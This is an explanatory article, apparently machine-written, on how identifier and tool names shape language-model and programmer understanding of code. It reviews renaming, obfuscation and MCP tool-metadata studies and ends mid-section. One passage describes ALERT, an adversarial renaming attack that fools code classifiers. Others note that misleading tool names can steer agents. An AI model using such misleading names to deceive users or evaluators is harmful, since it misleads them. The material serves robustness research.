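# How language models read meaning and instructions into identifier names in code and tools

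## What identifiers are and how a language model reads them

An identifier is a name that a programmer chose for something in code or in an interface, such as a function, a variable, a parameter or a field in a record. The computer uses identifiers to tell things apart, and what the words mean mostly doesn't matter to how it runs the code. A function named `total_price` would run the same if it were named `x7`. Programmers choose names carefully because the words matter to people. Large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, also process the words because they receive code as text. These models now write and repair software, and as agents they call outside services through interfaces that contain many names. A name can therefore change how a model describes a piece of code, which service it calls and how it answers, even where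 the name makes no difference to the computer.

Researchers often describe code as having two channels. *NatGen* (2022), a paper on training models to rewrite awkward code as natural code, distinguishes a formal channel, which compilers and interpreters use, from a natural channel of variable names and comments, which people use. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017) calls the same two channels algorithmic and explanatory. Most experiments on names vary the natural channel by renaming identifiers and keep the formal channel fixed.

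### Binding and consistent renaming

A binding ties a name to a thing. According to Python's *Execution model*, the chapter of the official language reference on this subject, each occurrence of a name in a program refers to some binding of that name, and fixed rules settle which one. Function definitions, parameters, assignments and loop headers all create bindings. Here is a small function that adds up prices:

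```python
def total_price(prices):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        total = total + price
    return total
```

The first line binds `total_price` and the parameter `prices`, the second binds `total`, and the loop header binds `price`. Consistent renaming replaces a name everywhere it refers to the same thing. Its other name, alpha-renaming, comes from the lambda calculus, a formal system for computation that Alonzo Church introduced in the 1930s. With anonymous names, placeholders that reveal nothing about the purpose of the code, the function looks like this:

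```python
def func0(var0):
    var1 = 0
    for var2 in var0:
        var1 = var1 + var2
    return var1
```

And with misleading names, which suggest a behaviour that the code does not have:

```python
def highest_price(prices):
    highest = 0
    for price in prices:
        highest = highest + price
    return highest
```

Given the prices 3, 5 and 4, all three versions return 12, though the last one looks as if it should return 5. That is an understandable mistake, because a loop that finds the highest price often starts from zero and goes through the list in the same way. The line with the plus sign shows that this loop adds the prices.

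Renaming can change what a program does if the new name is already in use. If a programmer renamed `price` to `total`, the loop would overwrite the running sum on every pass and the function would return 8. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) built a renaming framework called Face/Off to test language models. To rule out other accidental changes, they compare the program's syntax tree (the structure a parser extracts from it) before and after renaming, and require that only the chosen names differ.

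### Where renaming is not neutral

Some programs use ordinary strings to look up names while they run, for example through Python's built-in `getattr()`. In Real Python's *getattr()*, the call `getattr(jane, "name")` fetches the attribute `name` from an object that represents a person. If someone renames the attribute to `label` but doesn't change the string, the program fails with an error or, if the call supplies a default value, continues with that default, which is arguably worse. Code that builds and executes other code from strings can break in the same way. Shen and colleagues leave such cases out of their renamings.

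Public interfaces are a second exception. Other people's programs may call `total_price` by name, and a call such as `total_price(prices=[3, 5, 4])` also depends on the parameter name. Renaming either is safe only if every caller changes too, and a library's author usually cannot update every caller. The same applies to field names in a data format that two systems exchange.

The remaining exception, a name defined outside the snippet, matters most for interpreting experiments. Suppose the last line of the example were `return add_tax(total)`, and `add_tax` were defined elsewhere. A programmer could rename `add_tax` throughout the project without changing what the program does, but a reader who sees only this snippet has no evidence of what the function does except its name. If the name is changed to `func1`, the reader loses information that the task requires, so a worse answer doesn't show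 careless reading. Shen and colleagues therefore restrict their standard test to names bound inside the snippet and treat external names separately.

Even the self-contained version has a milder form of the problem, because nothing in its structure shows that the numbers are prices. A model that describes the anonymous version as "adds up the numbers in a list" has read it correctly. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) build their study around the difference between summarizing what code is for, which may legitimately depend on names, and predicting what it returns, which should not. A drop in summary quality is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than a drop in the accuracy of predicted outputs.

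### From a name to a prediction

Before a model reads code, software cuts the text into tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary. *On the Effect of Token Merging on Pre-trained Models for Code* (2025) describes one of the most common methods, byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the characters or character sequences that most often occur together. Frequent strings become single tokens, while rare ones stay in pieces, so a long identifier such as `getUserDetails` often reaches the model as several tokens.

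The pieces are often ordinary words or parts of words, so a model can infer something about the meaning of a name it wasn't trained on. Even if `getUserDetails` never appeared in its training data, "get", "user" and "details" appeared many times. This is useful because programmers often coin names; according to the 2017 survey, code has a higher rate of new words than ordinary text. However, how a name is split depends on its spelling. Python accepts both `totalPrice` and `total_price`, but a model may receive them as different sequences, and *TokDrift* (2025) found that changing only the casing style of names can change a model's output.

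Once the tokens are in the context, they condition everything the model writes afterwards. The standard way to write this down gives a sequence of tokens a₁ … aₙ the probability

p(a₁ … aₙ) = p(a₁) · p(a₂ | a₁) · … · p(aₙ | a₁ … aₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of one token given all those before it. The formula has no separate slot for names. The token "highest" sits among the conditions on the same footing as the plus sign, and training alone determines how much weight each of them gets.

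### Why names usually predict behaviour

Training is likely to give names some weight because of the naturalness hypothesis. *On the Naturalness of Software* (Hindle, Barr and colleagues, 2012) argued that although programming languages permit endlessly complicated programs, the programs people actually write are mostly simple and repetitive, so simple statistics can predict them.

They tested this with n-gram models, which apply the formula above but look back only a few tokens. The yardstick was cross-entropy, the average number of bits of surprise per token:

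H = −(1/n) · Σ log₂ p(aᵢ | a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

Three bits of surprise correspond to a choice among eight equally likely tokens. On English text, surprise per token fell from about 10 bits to just under 8 as the models used more context. On ten Java projects with comments removed, it was far lower, typically between 3 and 4 bits.

Java's strict grammar must explain part of that gap, but it cannot explain all of it, because a model trained on one project predicted the other projects less well than its own. Hindle and colleagues attribute this to each project's vocabulary and habits. They built a code-completion tool on the same statistics, and about half of its successful suggestions were project-specific tokens rather than language keywords.

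Predicting what code does from its names goes further than predicting the next token. Hindle and colleagues only conjectured that, because programmers repeat themselves, deeper properties of a program will usually show on its surface, where they are easy to detect. They admitted that this general claim was "a leap of faith". One of their examples is `strcat`, a C function that joins strings without checking the available space. Its presence in a program is evidence of a possible memory error, but not proof of one.

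The conjecture is easy to believe for names. People who write `total_price` nearly always mean to add something up, so a model that guesses this from the name will nearly always be right, often without reading the whole function body. Shen and colleagues accept this and do not ask models to ignore names. They question whether a model still depends on the name when it is missing or the body contradicts it.

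### What an agent sees of a tool

Inside a code repository an agent in doubt can open the function and read it. With a tool, meaning a function that a model can call through an interface, it normally cannot. Many applications connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard under which separate servers offer tools and the application passes a list of them to the model. An entry in such a list might look like this:

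```json
{
  "name": "office-mail_send_email",
  "description": "Send a message from the user's account.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to": {"type": "string"},
      "subject": {"type": "string"},
      "body": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["to", "body"]
  }
}
```

Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, divide what the model sees into four parts. The first line here contains two of them, the server name (`office-mail`) and the tool name (`send_email`), which the host application joins together. The description comes next, followed by the parameter schema, which lists the inputs with their names, types and grouping. The entry doesn't include the code that sends the message, so it would look the same if that code also sent a copy to a third party or only saved a draft.

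The standard does little to close that gap. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a tool name have 1 to 128 characters from a limited set and be unique within its server, but it leaves the server's author to make the name fit the behaviour. A tool may also carry annotations about its behaviour, which applications must treat as untrusted unless the server is trusted. An optional output schema lets the application check the form of a result, but not whether the value matches the field's name. A server that put the humidity into a field named `temperature` would pass, since both are numbers.

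Names in this setting are therefore close to the `add_tax` case. Before the first call, they make up a large part of the available evidence. They are also a public interface, so a call under a new name fails unless the server or an intermediate layer also supports that name.

### Three ways a name can act

A name may change a model's output by suggesting a meaning, by triggering recall of memorised material, or by acting as an instruction. Renaming an identifier can change the answer in all three cases, so researchers need different experiments to distinguish them.

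If a model uses names as cues to meaning, a misleading name should have a directional effect, shifting the output towards what the name suggests. Suppose a function called `highest_price` does not return the highest price, and a model is asked what it returns for 3, 5 and 4. An answer of 5 follows the name, while a wrong answer of 11 is just a slip. If wrong answers over many freshly written programs tend to match what the names suggest, the model is taking meaning from them. Shen and colleagues test for this by giving a function the names from an unrelated "donor" snippet and checking whether the model's output drifts towards the donor's subject. Errors under anonymous names are weaker evidence, since text full of `var0` and `var1` is unusual and may cause errors for that reason alone.

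A model may also recognise an identifier from code it has memorised. `QuerySet`, for example, is a class in Django, a popular web framework whose code has been public for years. A model that meets the name may recall the surrounding files, or even the known repair for a known bug, without working anything out from the code at hand. Researchers can detect this by swapping the name for one that sounds just as natural, then comparing results on old public tasks with results on tasks newer than the model. Names that are merely less informative or a little misleading should lower success on both sets, whereas removing a cue for recall should lower it only on the familiar set. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) renames `QuerySet` to `LedgerSuite` for this purpose. In its tests, a wider disguise that included such renaming lowered success on familiar tasks but not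 on newer ones.

A name acts as an instruction when the model carries out the action it describes. This is clearest in structured output, where the model must fill in labelled fields in a format such as JSON. Under constrained decoding, software rules out any token that would break the format at each step, so the field name, or schema key, is in place before there is a value for it to describe. In *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, Yifan Le (2026) replaced the neutral key `steps` with a sentence instructing the model to reason step by step and kept the output structure fixed. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose for some models and fell for others. There was no code for the key to explain, and a link to one memorised solution is unlikely. Still, a change in accuracy shows only that the wording had an influence, because a long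 and unusual key might disrupt the model's output. It would be better evidence of an instruction if the model reasoned at greater length after a key with an instruction to do so, but not after an irrelevant key of the same length.

One name can do more than one of these things at once. A parameter named `recipient_id` suggests that the tool expects an identifier, not an email address, and it may also lead an agent to look up the identifier.

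Many of these tests compare success rates under two sets of names. For coding tasks, the usual rate is Pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves on a single attempt. Percentage points measure the difference between two rates, so a fall from 50% to 40% is ten percentage points, even though the model solves a fifth fewer tasks. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. When the interval for a difference excludes zero, chance alone is a poor explanation for the difference.

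## Experiments on how names affect human programmers

Researchers were testing how names affect programmers long before language models wrote code. Their experiments provide a baseline for judging models, because a competent programmer might make the same mistake as a model when a name is misleading. The experiments also used the same kinds of names that researchers later gave to models: meaningful, anonymous and, in a few cases, misleading.

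### Names as beacons

Experienced programmers often guess early what a piece of code is for and then look for confirmation. Researchers call a feature that prompts such a guess a beacon. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson (2017) define a beacon as a piece of code that reveals more about the purpose of the whole than its own small job requires. For example, the function name `total_price` is a beacon because it also suggests what the loop inside the function is doing.

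Early work on beacons looked at typical lines of code, such as the swap of two elements that indicates a sorting routine. Gellenbeck and Cook showed in 1991 that meaningful procedure and variable names are beacons too. Susan Wiedenbeck found that a beacon in a program where it didn't belong led programmers to initially misinterpret what the program did. Her false beacons were lines of code, so the finding applies to names only by analogy, and programmers may correct their first interpretation as they read further.

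Beginners seem to make little use of beacons. Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck (2002), in *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers*, found that experienced programmers concentrated on the important areas of a program, while novices hardly distinguished between areas. Names may therefore have a smaller effect in an experiment with beginners than in the same experiment with experienced programmers.

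### Finding bugs with better and worse names

In *Shorter identifier names take longer to comprehend* (2019), Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt asked 72 developers, nearly all of them professionals, to find errors in 15-line C# functions. Each function came in three versions, with full words, abbreviations or single letters as names (for example, `request`, `rqs` or `a`). A comment at the top described what the function should do and explained the short names.

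Developers found semantic defects, where the code runs but does the wrong thing, faster when names were full words. The median improvement was 21% over letters and 13% over abbreviations, and abbreviations had no advantage over letters. When developers looked for syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, the names made no measurable difference. Full words helped when developers had to understand the code, so it is unlikely that they were simply visually easier to read.

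To illustrate the likely reason, Hofmeister and colleagues describe a login function that compares the password with the user name. The mistake is easy to spot when the variables have those names, but with single letters the reader has to remember which is which. The experiment gave this explanation some support, because the screen showed only seven lines of code at a time and developers who worked with letters scrolled back to the explanatory comment more often. A language model has the whole function in its context, so it may not have this particular difficulty.

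In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, Schankin, Berger and colleagues (2018) used almost the same method to compare short names with more descriptive ones, such as `input` with `notConverted`. Their 88 Java programmers, many of them students, found semantic defects about 14% (roughly 30 seconds) faster with the descriptive names. This main result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048, against the usual threshold of 0.05). Names again had no measurable effect on the search for syntax errors.

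Descriptive names seemed to help more experienced programmers more. With such names, the average time of the more experienced half fell from 208 to 160 seconds. The average for the less experienced half fell from 238 to 226 seconds, a difference that could easily be chance. This fits the finding that novices hardly use beacons. However, Schankin and colleagues tested each half separately, which they point out cannot establish a difference between the halves.

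Both effects are modest. In each experiment, naming style accounted for about 2% of the variation in how quickly people found the defects. Both teams excluded anyone who needed more than three attempts at a defect, so the times cover only people who succeeded, and we can learn little from them about whether bad names lead programmers to wrong conclusions.

### Original names that turned out to mislead

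Avidan and Feitelson found evidence on that question by accident. They asked nine professional developers to explain what six real Java methods from popular open-source libraries did. They always hid the method's name. For some methods, a developer saw the original variable names from the start. For the others, the variable names were first replaced with single letters, and the experimenter then revealed the original parameter names and local variable names in two separate stages, in random order. They timed how long each developer took to explain each method correctly.

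| Method | Original names from the start | Single letters at first |
|---|---|---|
| `reverse` | 2.5–8 minutes | 7–19 minutes |
| `indexOfAny` | 2–7 minutes | 12.5–22 minutes |
| `substringsBetween` | 6–15 minutes | 15–18 minutes |
| `repeat` | 3.5–6.5 minutes | 5–11 minutes |
| `replaceChars` | 4.5–10 minutes, but two of four answers wrong | 8–12 minutes, all correct |
| `abbreviateMiddle` | one wrong answer, one developer gave up after 21 minutes | about the same time, all correct |

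The original names saved a lot of time on the first three methods, and the differences were statistically significant even with such small groups. Names could also draw attention to a detail of the code. The method `reverse` reverses part of an array up to, but not including, an end position, which is why the code contains a "-1". Everyone who started with letters in place of the names missed that the end position was excluded until they saw the parameter name `endIndexExclusive`.

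The most instructive case is `replaceChars`, a method that swaps individual characters. With the search characters "ab" and the replacements "xy", it turns "back" into "yxck". Two of the four developers who saw the parameter names `searchChars` and `replaceChars` from the start decided that it replaces one whole string with another, which would leave "back" unchanged because it doesn't contain "ab". The names had suggested this mistake to them, so it is a small example of a directional effect in people. The parameters' types also contributed, since they were strings rather than lists of characters. In `abbreviateMiddle`, the mismatch was cruder because a variable called `targetSting` (misspelled in the original) held a number.

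These results don't establish that misleading names are worse than none, because the developers who started with letters eventually saw the misleading names too. With `replaceChars`, they always reached the right answer once they had the first batch of names, whether it contained the parameters or the local variables. Studying the code before seeing the names may have protected them. Avidan and Feitelson also noticed only afterwards that these methods had bad names, so they had no version with good names for comparison.

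They did plan to compare parameters with local variables. Developers found the parameter names more helpful in 79% of cases. One explanation is that a reader can often work out what a local variable holds from the line that computes it, whereas a parameter's value comes from outside the function.

### How people choose and interpret names

A name can mislead even if its author chose it with care, because another person might have chosen differently. Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues (2021), in *How Developers Choose Names*, described programming situations to 234 students and professional developers and asked them to name the variables, constants and functions involved. If pᵢ is the share of people who chose name i, the chance that two people pick the same name is

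P = Σ pᵢ²

The median chance that two people gave the same name was 6.9% across 47 versions of the naming questions. The chance was much higher for some versions. For example, it was 65% for the data structure that represents a maze when people read the description in Hebrew, because 28 of the 35 gave the same name.

The researchers used Hebrew descriptions because people copy words from what they have just read. In one scenario, about a credit card that earns rewards, almost everyone who read an English description containing the word "benefit" used that word in the names they chose. Those who read the Hebrew version also used "treat", "gift" and "bonus".

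The 6.9% somewhat overstates the disagreement, because `max_benefits` and `max_benefits_per_month` count as different names although they share most of their meaning. People were also better at understanding each other's names than at coming up with the same ones. When Feitelson and colleagues showed participants existing names and asked what they meant, most people usually agreed on the general idea.

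Participants agreed less on the details. Everyone thought that `pay(hours, rate)` had to do with wages, but 49 people thought it calculated the amount owed and 36 thought it transferred the money. When asked to write the line of an image's `resize(factor)` that updates the width, 60% of participants multiplied the width by the factor, 22% set the width equal to the factor, and 5% divided by it. They had only a name and a list of parameters, which is roughly what an agent has when it chooses a tool from a list. An agent that called `pay` to calculate wages could end up transferring the money.

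In *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments*, Alpern, Lazer and colleagues (2024) repeated parts of this work in three new experiments. In two of them, they replaced the verbal descriptions with code whose variables had single-letter names and asked people to supply better ones. They reproduced the main results: names varied widely, two developers rarely chose the same one, and experienced developers used slightly longer names than inexperienced students.

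A method for choosing names that the 2021 study had proposed also held up when Alpern and colleagues retested it. People using the method decide which concepts a name should contain, pick a word for each concept, and put the words together. Judges preferred names produced this way, whereas telling people that longer names are better did not help. Alpern and colleagues retested how people choose names, not how names affect readers, so their results don't strengthen the bug-finding results.

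### People and models on the same functions

Two studies from 2026 allow a direct comparison of people with language models. Both used obfuscated code, which is deliberately made hard to read without changing what it does. The human study, *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), reports an experiment in which 50 computer science undergraduates predicted what short functions return for a given input. Ten functions were in Python and ten in JavaScript, and each had five versions: original variable names, anonymous names, misleading names, a scrambled order of execution, and anonymous names combined with scrambling. Each student answered 12 questions and never saw the same function twice.

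The misleading names were chosen at random from names in real code, and all the names for one function came from the same subject area. For example, `fibfib`, a function that computes a sequence related to the Fibonacci sequence, became `smoothArea`. Such a name is out of place but doesn't suggest any particular wrong output, so the experiment can detect extra errors but can hardly show whether names push programmers toward a specific wrong answer.

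The follow-up, *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026), gave the same 100 function versions to seven open models with at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Four were reasoning-tuned, meaning they were trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. One was instruction-tuned, or trained to follow requests, and two were specialized for code. The researchers varied the prompt in 21 ways, for example by asking for a line-by-line simulation or limiting the length of the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for the versions that differ only in their names.

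| | Original names | Anonymous names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B (reasoning) | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |
| Phi-4 Mini (reasoning) | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning) | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (instruction) | 15.6 | 23.4 | 12.4 |
| CodeLlama-7B (code) | 12.4 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
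| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B (code) | 9.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 |

Students' accuracy was 2.4 percentage points lower with misleading names than with the original ones, a gap that three more correct answers would have closed, given about 120 answers per version. Changing the names lowered accuracy in JavaScript, from 43% with the original names to 21% with anonymous names and 26% with misleading ones, but raised it in Python, from 38% to 53% and 50%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names encouraged hasty guesses and that losing them forced students to read the code. That is possible, but the pattern may not replicate, because there were only ten functions per language and most of these percentages are based on about 60 answers.

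The two strongest models behaved differently. Anonymous names had almost no effect on their scores, but misleading names lowered the DeepSeek reasoning model's score by 12 points and SmolLM3's by 11, mostly in JavaScript. This is better evidence that misleading names can be worse than anonymous ones, because here the comparison was planned and the models never saw the original names. The result also counts against simple memorisation as the explanation. The functions come from a public benchmark that the models may have seen in training, but anonymous names should also interfere with recall, and they had almost no effect.

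Both studies have the same design flaw. In the misleading version, the function had a false name, while in every other version, including the original, it had a neutral one such as `myFunct`. Some of the loss may therefore come from the function name alone, and the results for the original version understate how much a good function name would have helped.

The weaker models' results are harder to interpret. Phi-4 Mini got nothing right under the plainest prompt, but it answered 65% of the original functions correctly when the prompt asked for a line-by-line simulation and included a worked example. Its average of 6% therefore reflects the prompts as much as its ability to read code.

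Le, Nguyen and Nguyen also tested whether the tasks that are hard for people are hard for models. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two groups order the tasks identically by difficulty and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation with people was between 0.30 and 0.47 for the reasoning-tuned models, 0.08 for the instruction-tuned model, and 0.02 and 0.10 for the code models. Phi-4 Mini had the highest correlation, so agreement with people about difficulty is not the same as accuracy.

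The types of model differ clearly in these numbers, but the difference is hard to attribute to reasoning training. The comparison includes only one instruction-tuned model, and both code models date from 2023, while the reasoning models came out in 2025. Newer training data or better general ability could explain some of the difference.

The students also increased their effort more than the models did. They took about 140 seconds per question with the original code and about a minute longer with the altered versions. Under misleading names, correct answers took longer than wrong ones in both languages, as one would expect if quick readers trusted the names and slower ones checked them. On a second set of 50 functions, the models' written reasoning before a correct answer was only about 6% longer with misleading names than with the originals. The models may have lost accuracy partly because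 nothing prompted them to reason at greater length, although the student times and the reasoning lengths come from different functions.

Students with more than a year of experience in the language did better with misleading names (56%) than with the original ones (40%), and no model showed a similarly large gain. These students are called experts in the comparison, which is generous for undergraduates. No more than 15 of the 50 students qualified as experts in either language.

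The evidence that misleading names make models confidently wrong is weaker. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen measured confidence as the average probability a model assigned to the tokens of its own answer. Compared with anonymous names, misleading names lowered the confidence of wrong answers on 26 of the 50 functions and raised it on 24. Confident errors were most common, at 10% of answers, where the new names were far from the old ones in meaning and the model's uncertainty was concentrated on identifiers. The rate was 5% where neither condition held, but the 10% represents eight answers out of 80.

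### How much depends on the task

These experiments measured comprehension in different ways, and each measure also depends on something else. Predicting an output requires arithmetic as well as understanding. One question asked for the value of the `fibfib` function at 14, which is 927, and only one of the twelve students who saw it with original or misleading names got it right. Whether an explanation of a method counts as correct depends on what the experimenter accepts. In Avidan and Feitelson's experiment, everyone described the steps of `reverse` correctly, but nobody used a phrase such as "reversing the array". In the bug-finding experiments, a comment had already told the developers what the code was for.

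Differences in the task may explain why experiments on names sometimes disagree. In an earlier experiment by Lawrie and colleagues, programmers described what functions do, and abbreviations worked about as well as full words. Hofmeister and colleagues timed programmers as they searched for bugs and found abbreviations no better than single letters. They also note that naming style made a significant difference in only 3 of the 12 functions Lawrie tested.

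*Does Code Structure Affect Comprehension?* describes an experiment in which 113 people read six mathematical functions and gave each a suitable name. Some saw a single long expression, while others saw the same calculation broken into steps whose intermediate results had meaningful names. The results differed significantly between the two versions for only one function, possibly because names add little to a short formula.

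The evidence that meaningful names help with these tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much they help. The evidence that false names hurt people more than anonymous ones is much weaker, resting mainly on two Java methods and nine developers. The code was also short, at most 30 lines before any obfuscation, and came without the rest of its project. Neither Avidan and Feitelson's developers nor the students could run it. At work, a programmer who doubts a name can look at where the function is used, read its tests or run it.

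## Experiments that take the meaning out of names

Researchers were renaming identifiers to test models of code several years before the current language models appeared. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022) introduced ALERT, a program that tries natural-looking replacement names until a model gives a wrong answer. Against classifiers based on CodeBERT, an early model pretrained on code, ALERT succeeded 54% of the time on vulnerability detection, 28% on duplicate-code detection and 36% on author identification. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) measured an average success rate of only 20% for ALERT over three tasks. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2022) argued that names both help and mislead such models, and tried to separate the two effects. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were small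 and specialised and because an attack that searches for the most damaging name is weak evidence of the average effect of renaming.

### Summaries of classes and of competition code

In *When Names Disappear*, published in October 2025, Le, Pham and colleagues tested much larger, general models. They renamed the identifiers in Python programs in four ways, using:

- anonymous names, such as `class1`, `method1` and `var1`
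- look-alike names, which are strings of the letter l and the digit 1 that are hard to tell apart
- cross-domain names from an unrelated field, such as `adrenaline_fd` from medicine
- misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers

The first task was to summarize code from ClassEval and LiveCodeBench. ClassEval is a benchmark of Python classes, which bundle data with the functions (called methods) that work on it. LiveCodeBench is a collection of solutions to programming-competition problems. GPT-4o graded the summaries, and the table gives the scores out of 100 before and after renaming.

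| | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder 480B | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole classes | 87.3 → 58.7 | 87.2 → 72.1 | 87.7 → 76.7 | 86.2 → 66.4 |
| Single methods | 65.9 → 44.6 | 55.9 → 49.6 | 56.2 → 51.9 | 56.0 → 48.1 |
| Competition code | 73.4 → 70.1 | 87.7 → 82.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 | 77.5 → 78.2 |

Summaries of whole classes lost almost 19 points on average, while summaries of competition code lost just over 3. One of the classes implements the game Minesweeper. When the code contained names such as `MinesweeperGame`, `sweep` and `check_won`, GPT-4o described the game and how a player wins. Without them, it described the code line by line, as updates to a grid and its neighbouring cells, and did not identify the game.

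Competition code loses less information when its variables are renamed. The median variable name is about 8 characters long in ClassEval but about 2 in LiveCodeBench, where many variables are single letters, and changing `n` to `var1` removes very little. The algorithm also tends to reveal the code's purpose. For example, one function compares the first character of a string with the last, the second with the second-last and so on, and each time writes the smaller character in both places. A reader can tell that it turns the string into a palindrome without meaningful variable names.

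Short variable names can't be the whole explanation, though. The palindrome function is called `makeSmallestPalindrome`, and *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that LiveCodeBench functions have meaningful names. If the renaming removed those names too, the models must have worked out each function's purpose from its structure or recognised a well-known competition problem.

The contrast between the benchmarks is also much weaker for single methods. Qwen3-Coder lost 6.3 points on ClassEval methods and 5.6 on competition code, and DeepSeek V3 lost slightly less on the methods. Both models lost the most when describing a whole class, whose purpose is often explicit in its name.

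The marking probably exaggerates how badly the models read the code. GPT-4o compared each summary with a reference summary, so an accurate description of the grid would lose marks if the reference mentioned Minesweeper. GPT-4o also marked its own summaries, yet its scores still fell the most. Le and colleagues pooled the renaming schemes in these scores, so some summaries may have scored badly because they repeated a false name, not because a useful name was missing.

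### Predicting what the code returns

The second task was to predict a program's output. For this, Le and colleagues kept only programs with many paths through the code, which left 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench. They prompted the models to simulate each program step by step and averaged the results of five runs. The table shows Pass@1 in percent.

| | Original | Anonymous | Look-alike | Cross-domain | Misleading |
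|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ClassEval** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| **LiveCodeBench** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
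| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Renaming lowered the score in 31 of 32 comparisons. The comparisons aren't independent, because they share eight baselines, but such a consistent drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

The effect is smaller than Le and colleagues suggest. They write that nearly all models suffered double-digit drops on LiveCodeBench, with reductions of more than 20–30% in several settings. But only 6 of the 16 LiveCodeBench scores fell by ten or more points, and only two, both from Llama 4 Maverick, fell by more than a fifth. In nearly half of all 32 comparisons, the score changed by less than five points.

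The samples are also small. Each ClassEval program counts for 2.7 points, so GPT-4o's loss of 6.4 points with anonymous names amounts to two or three programs. Le and colleagues give no confidence intervals. In a preliminary experiment, they report that scores fell from 85.7% to 76.1% on ClassEval and from 85.4% to 71.2% on LiveCodeBench, but they don't name the model, and these baselines don't match any in the table.

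Across both benchmarks and all four models, scores fell by 11.7 points with look-alike names, 5.6 with cross-domain names, 5.3 with anonymous names and 3.6 with misleading names. If the models had relied heavily on what names mean, misleading names should have lowered scores a lot, but they lowered them the least.

One likely reason look-alike names lowered scores so much more than anonymous names is that they are hard to tell apart. A model simulating a program in which every variable is a string of l's and 1's has to distinguish nearly identical names at every step. If it confuses two of them, it will probably get the answer wrong, even if it never used the meaning of the original names. Anonymous names are equally meaningless but easy to distinguish, so they are a better test of lost meaning. On ClassEval, DeepSeek V3 lost only 4.5 points with anonymous names, compared with 20.7 with look-alike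 names.

Other experiments rank the schemes differently. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which misleading names hurt the performance of CodeBERT-type models more than random strings did. In Le, Nguyen and Nguyen's comparison of models with students, the two strongest models also did worse with misleading names than with anonymous ones. Names can be misleading in different ways, so the experiments may not be measuring the same thing.

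### Do names unlock memorised answers?

Le and colleagues suspected that the models were partly reproducing memorized answers, since both benchmarks are public. To check, they had GPT-4o write new inputs for the programs and kept those that produced a different output from the benchmark's. A model that gave the benchmark's output for a new input had probably memorized it. The researchers left out programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true or false, because a match could easily be a coincidence.

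On LiveCodeBench with the original names, GPT-4o gave the old output 13 times and Llama 4 Maverick 9 times. With look-alike names, each gave it 5 times. With misleading names, GPT-4o gave it twice and Llama 4 Maverick 3 times. DeepSeek V3 never gave it on this benchmark. On ClassEval, the old output hardly ever appeared, even with the original names (once for GPT-4o and twice for DeepSeek V3).

This is fairly good evidence that names can trigger recall, at least in two of the models. Le and colleagues also conclude that benchmarks overestimate reasoning because names let models recall memorised answers, but their accuracy figures don't fit that conclusion well. Misleading names reduced GPT-4o's old answers most, from 13 to 2, yet its accuracy on the original LiveCodeBench inputs fell only from 82.9% to 82.3%. Look-alike names reduced the old answers less but lowered its accuracy by 14 points.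 DeepSeek V3 showed no recall on LiveCodeBench but still lost 7.5 points with look-alike names. The counts are small, but if lost recall were the main cause of the drops, accuracy should have fallen most where recall fell most.

The team also released ClassEval-Obf, a version of ClassEval with all four kinds of renaming. Most models scored 3 to 7% lower on its more complicated programs than on the original versions. Le and colleagues take these modest differences as a sign that the new benchmark is more reliable. That is hard to follow, because the differences measure how much a model depends on the original names, not how good the renamed version is. ClassEval-Obf is more useful alongside the original, since running both shows how much a model's score changes with renaming. It may become less useful if developers train models on the renamed programs, which are also public.

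### Newer models and models that reason

*CodeCrash* tested 17 models on predicting a program's output without written reasoning. Anonymous names lowered the models' scores by an average of 8.2 points on LiveCodeBench but only 2.4 on CRUXEval, a public set of 800 short Python functions. Lam and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that every CRUXEval function is already called `f`, so the function names have no meaning to remove.

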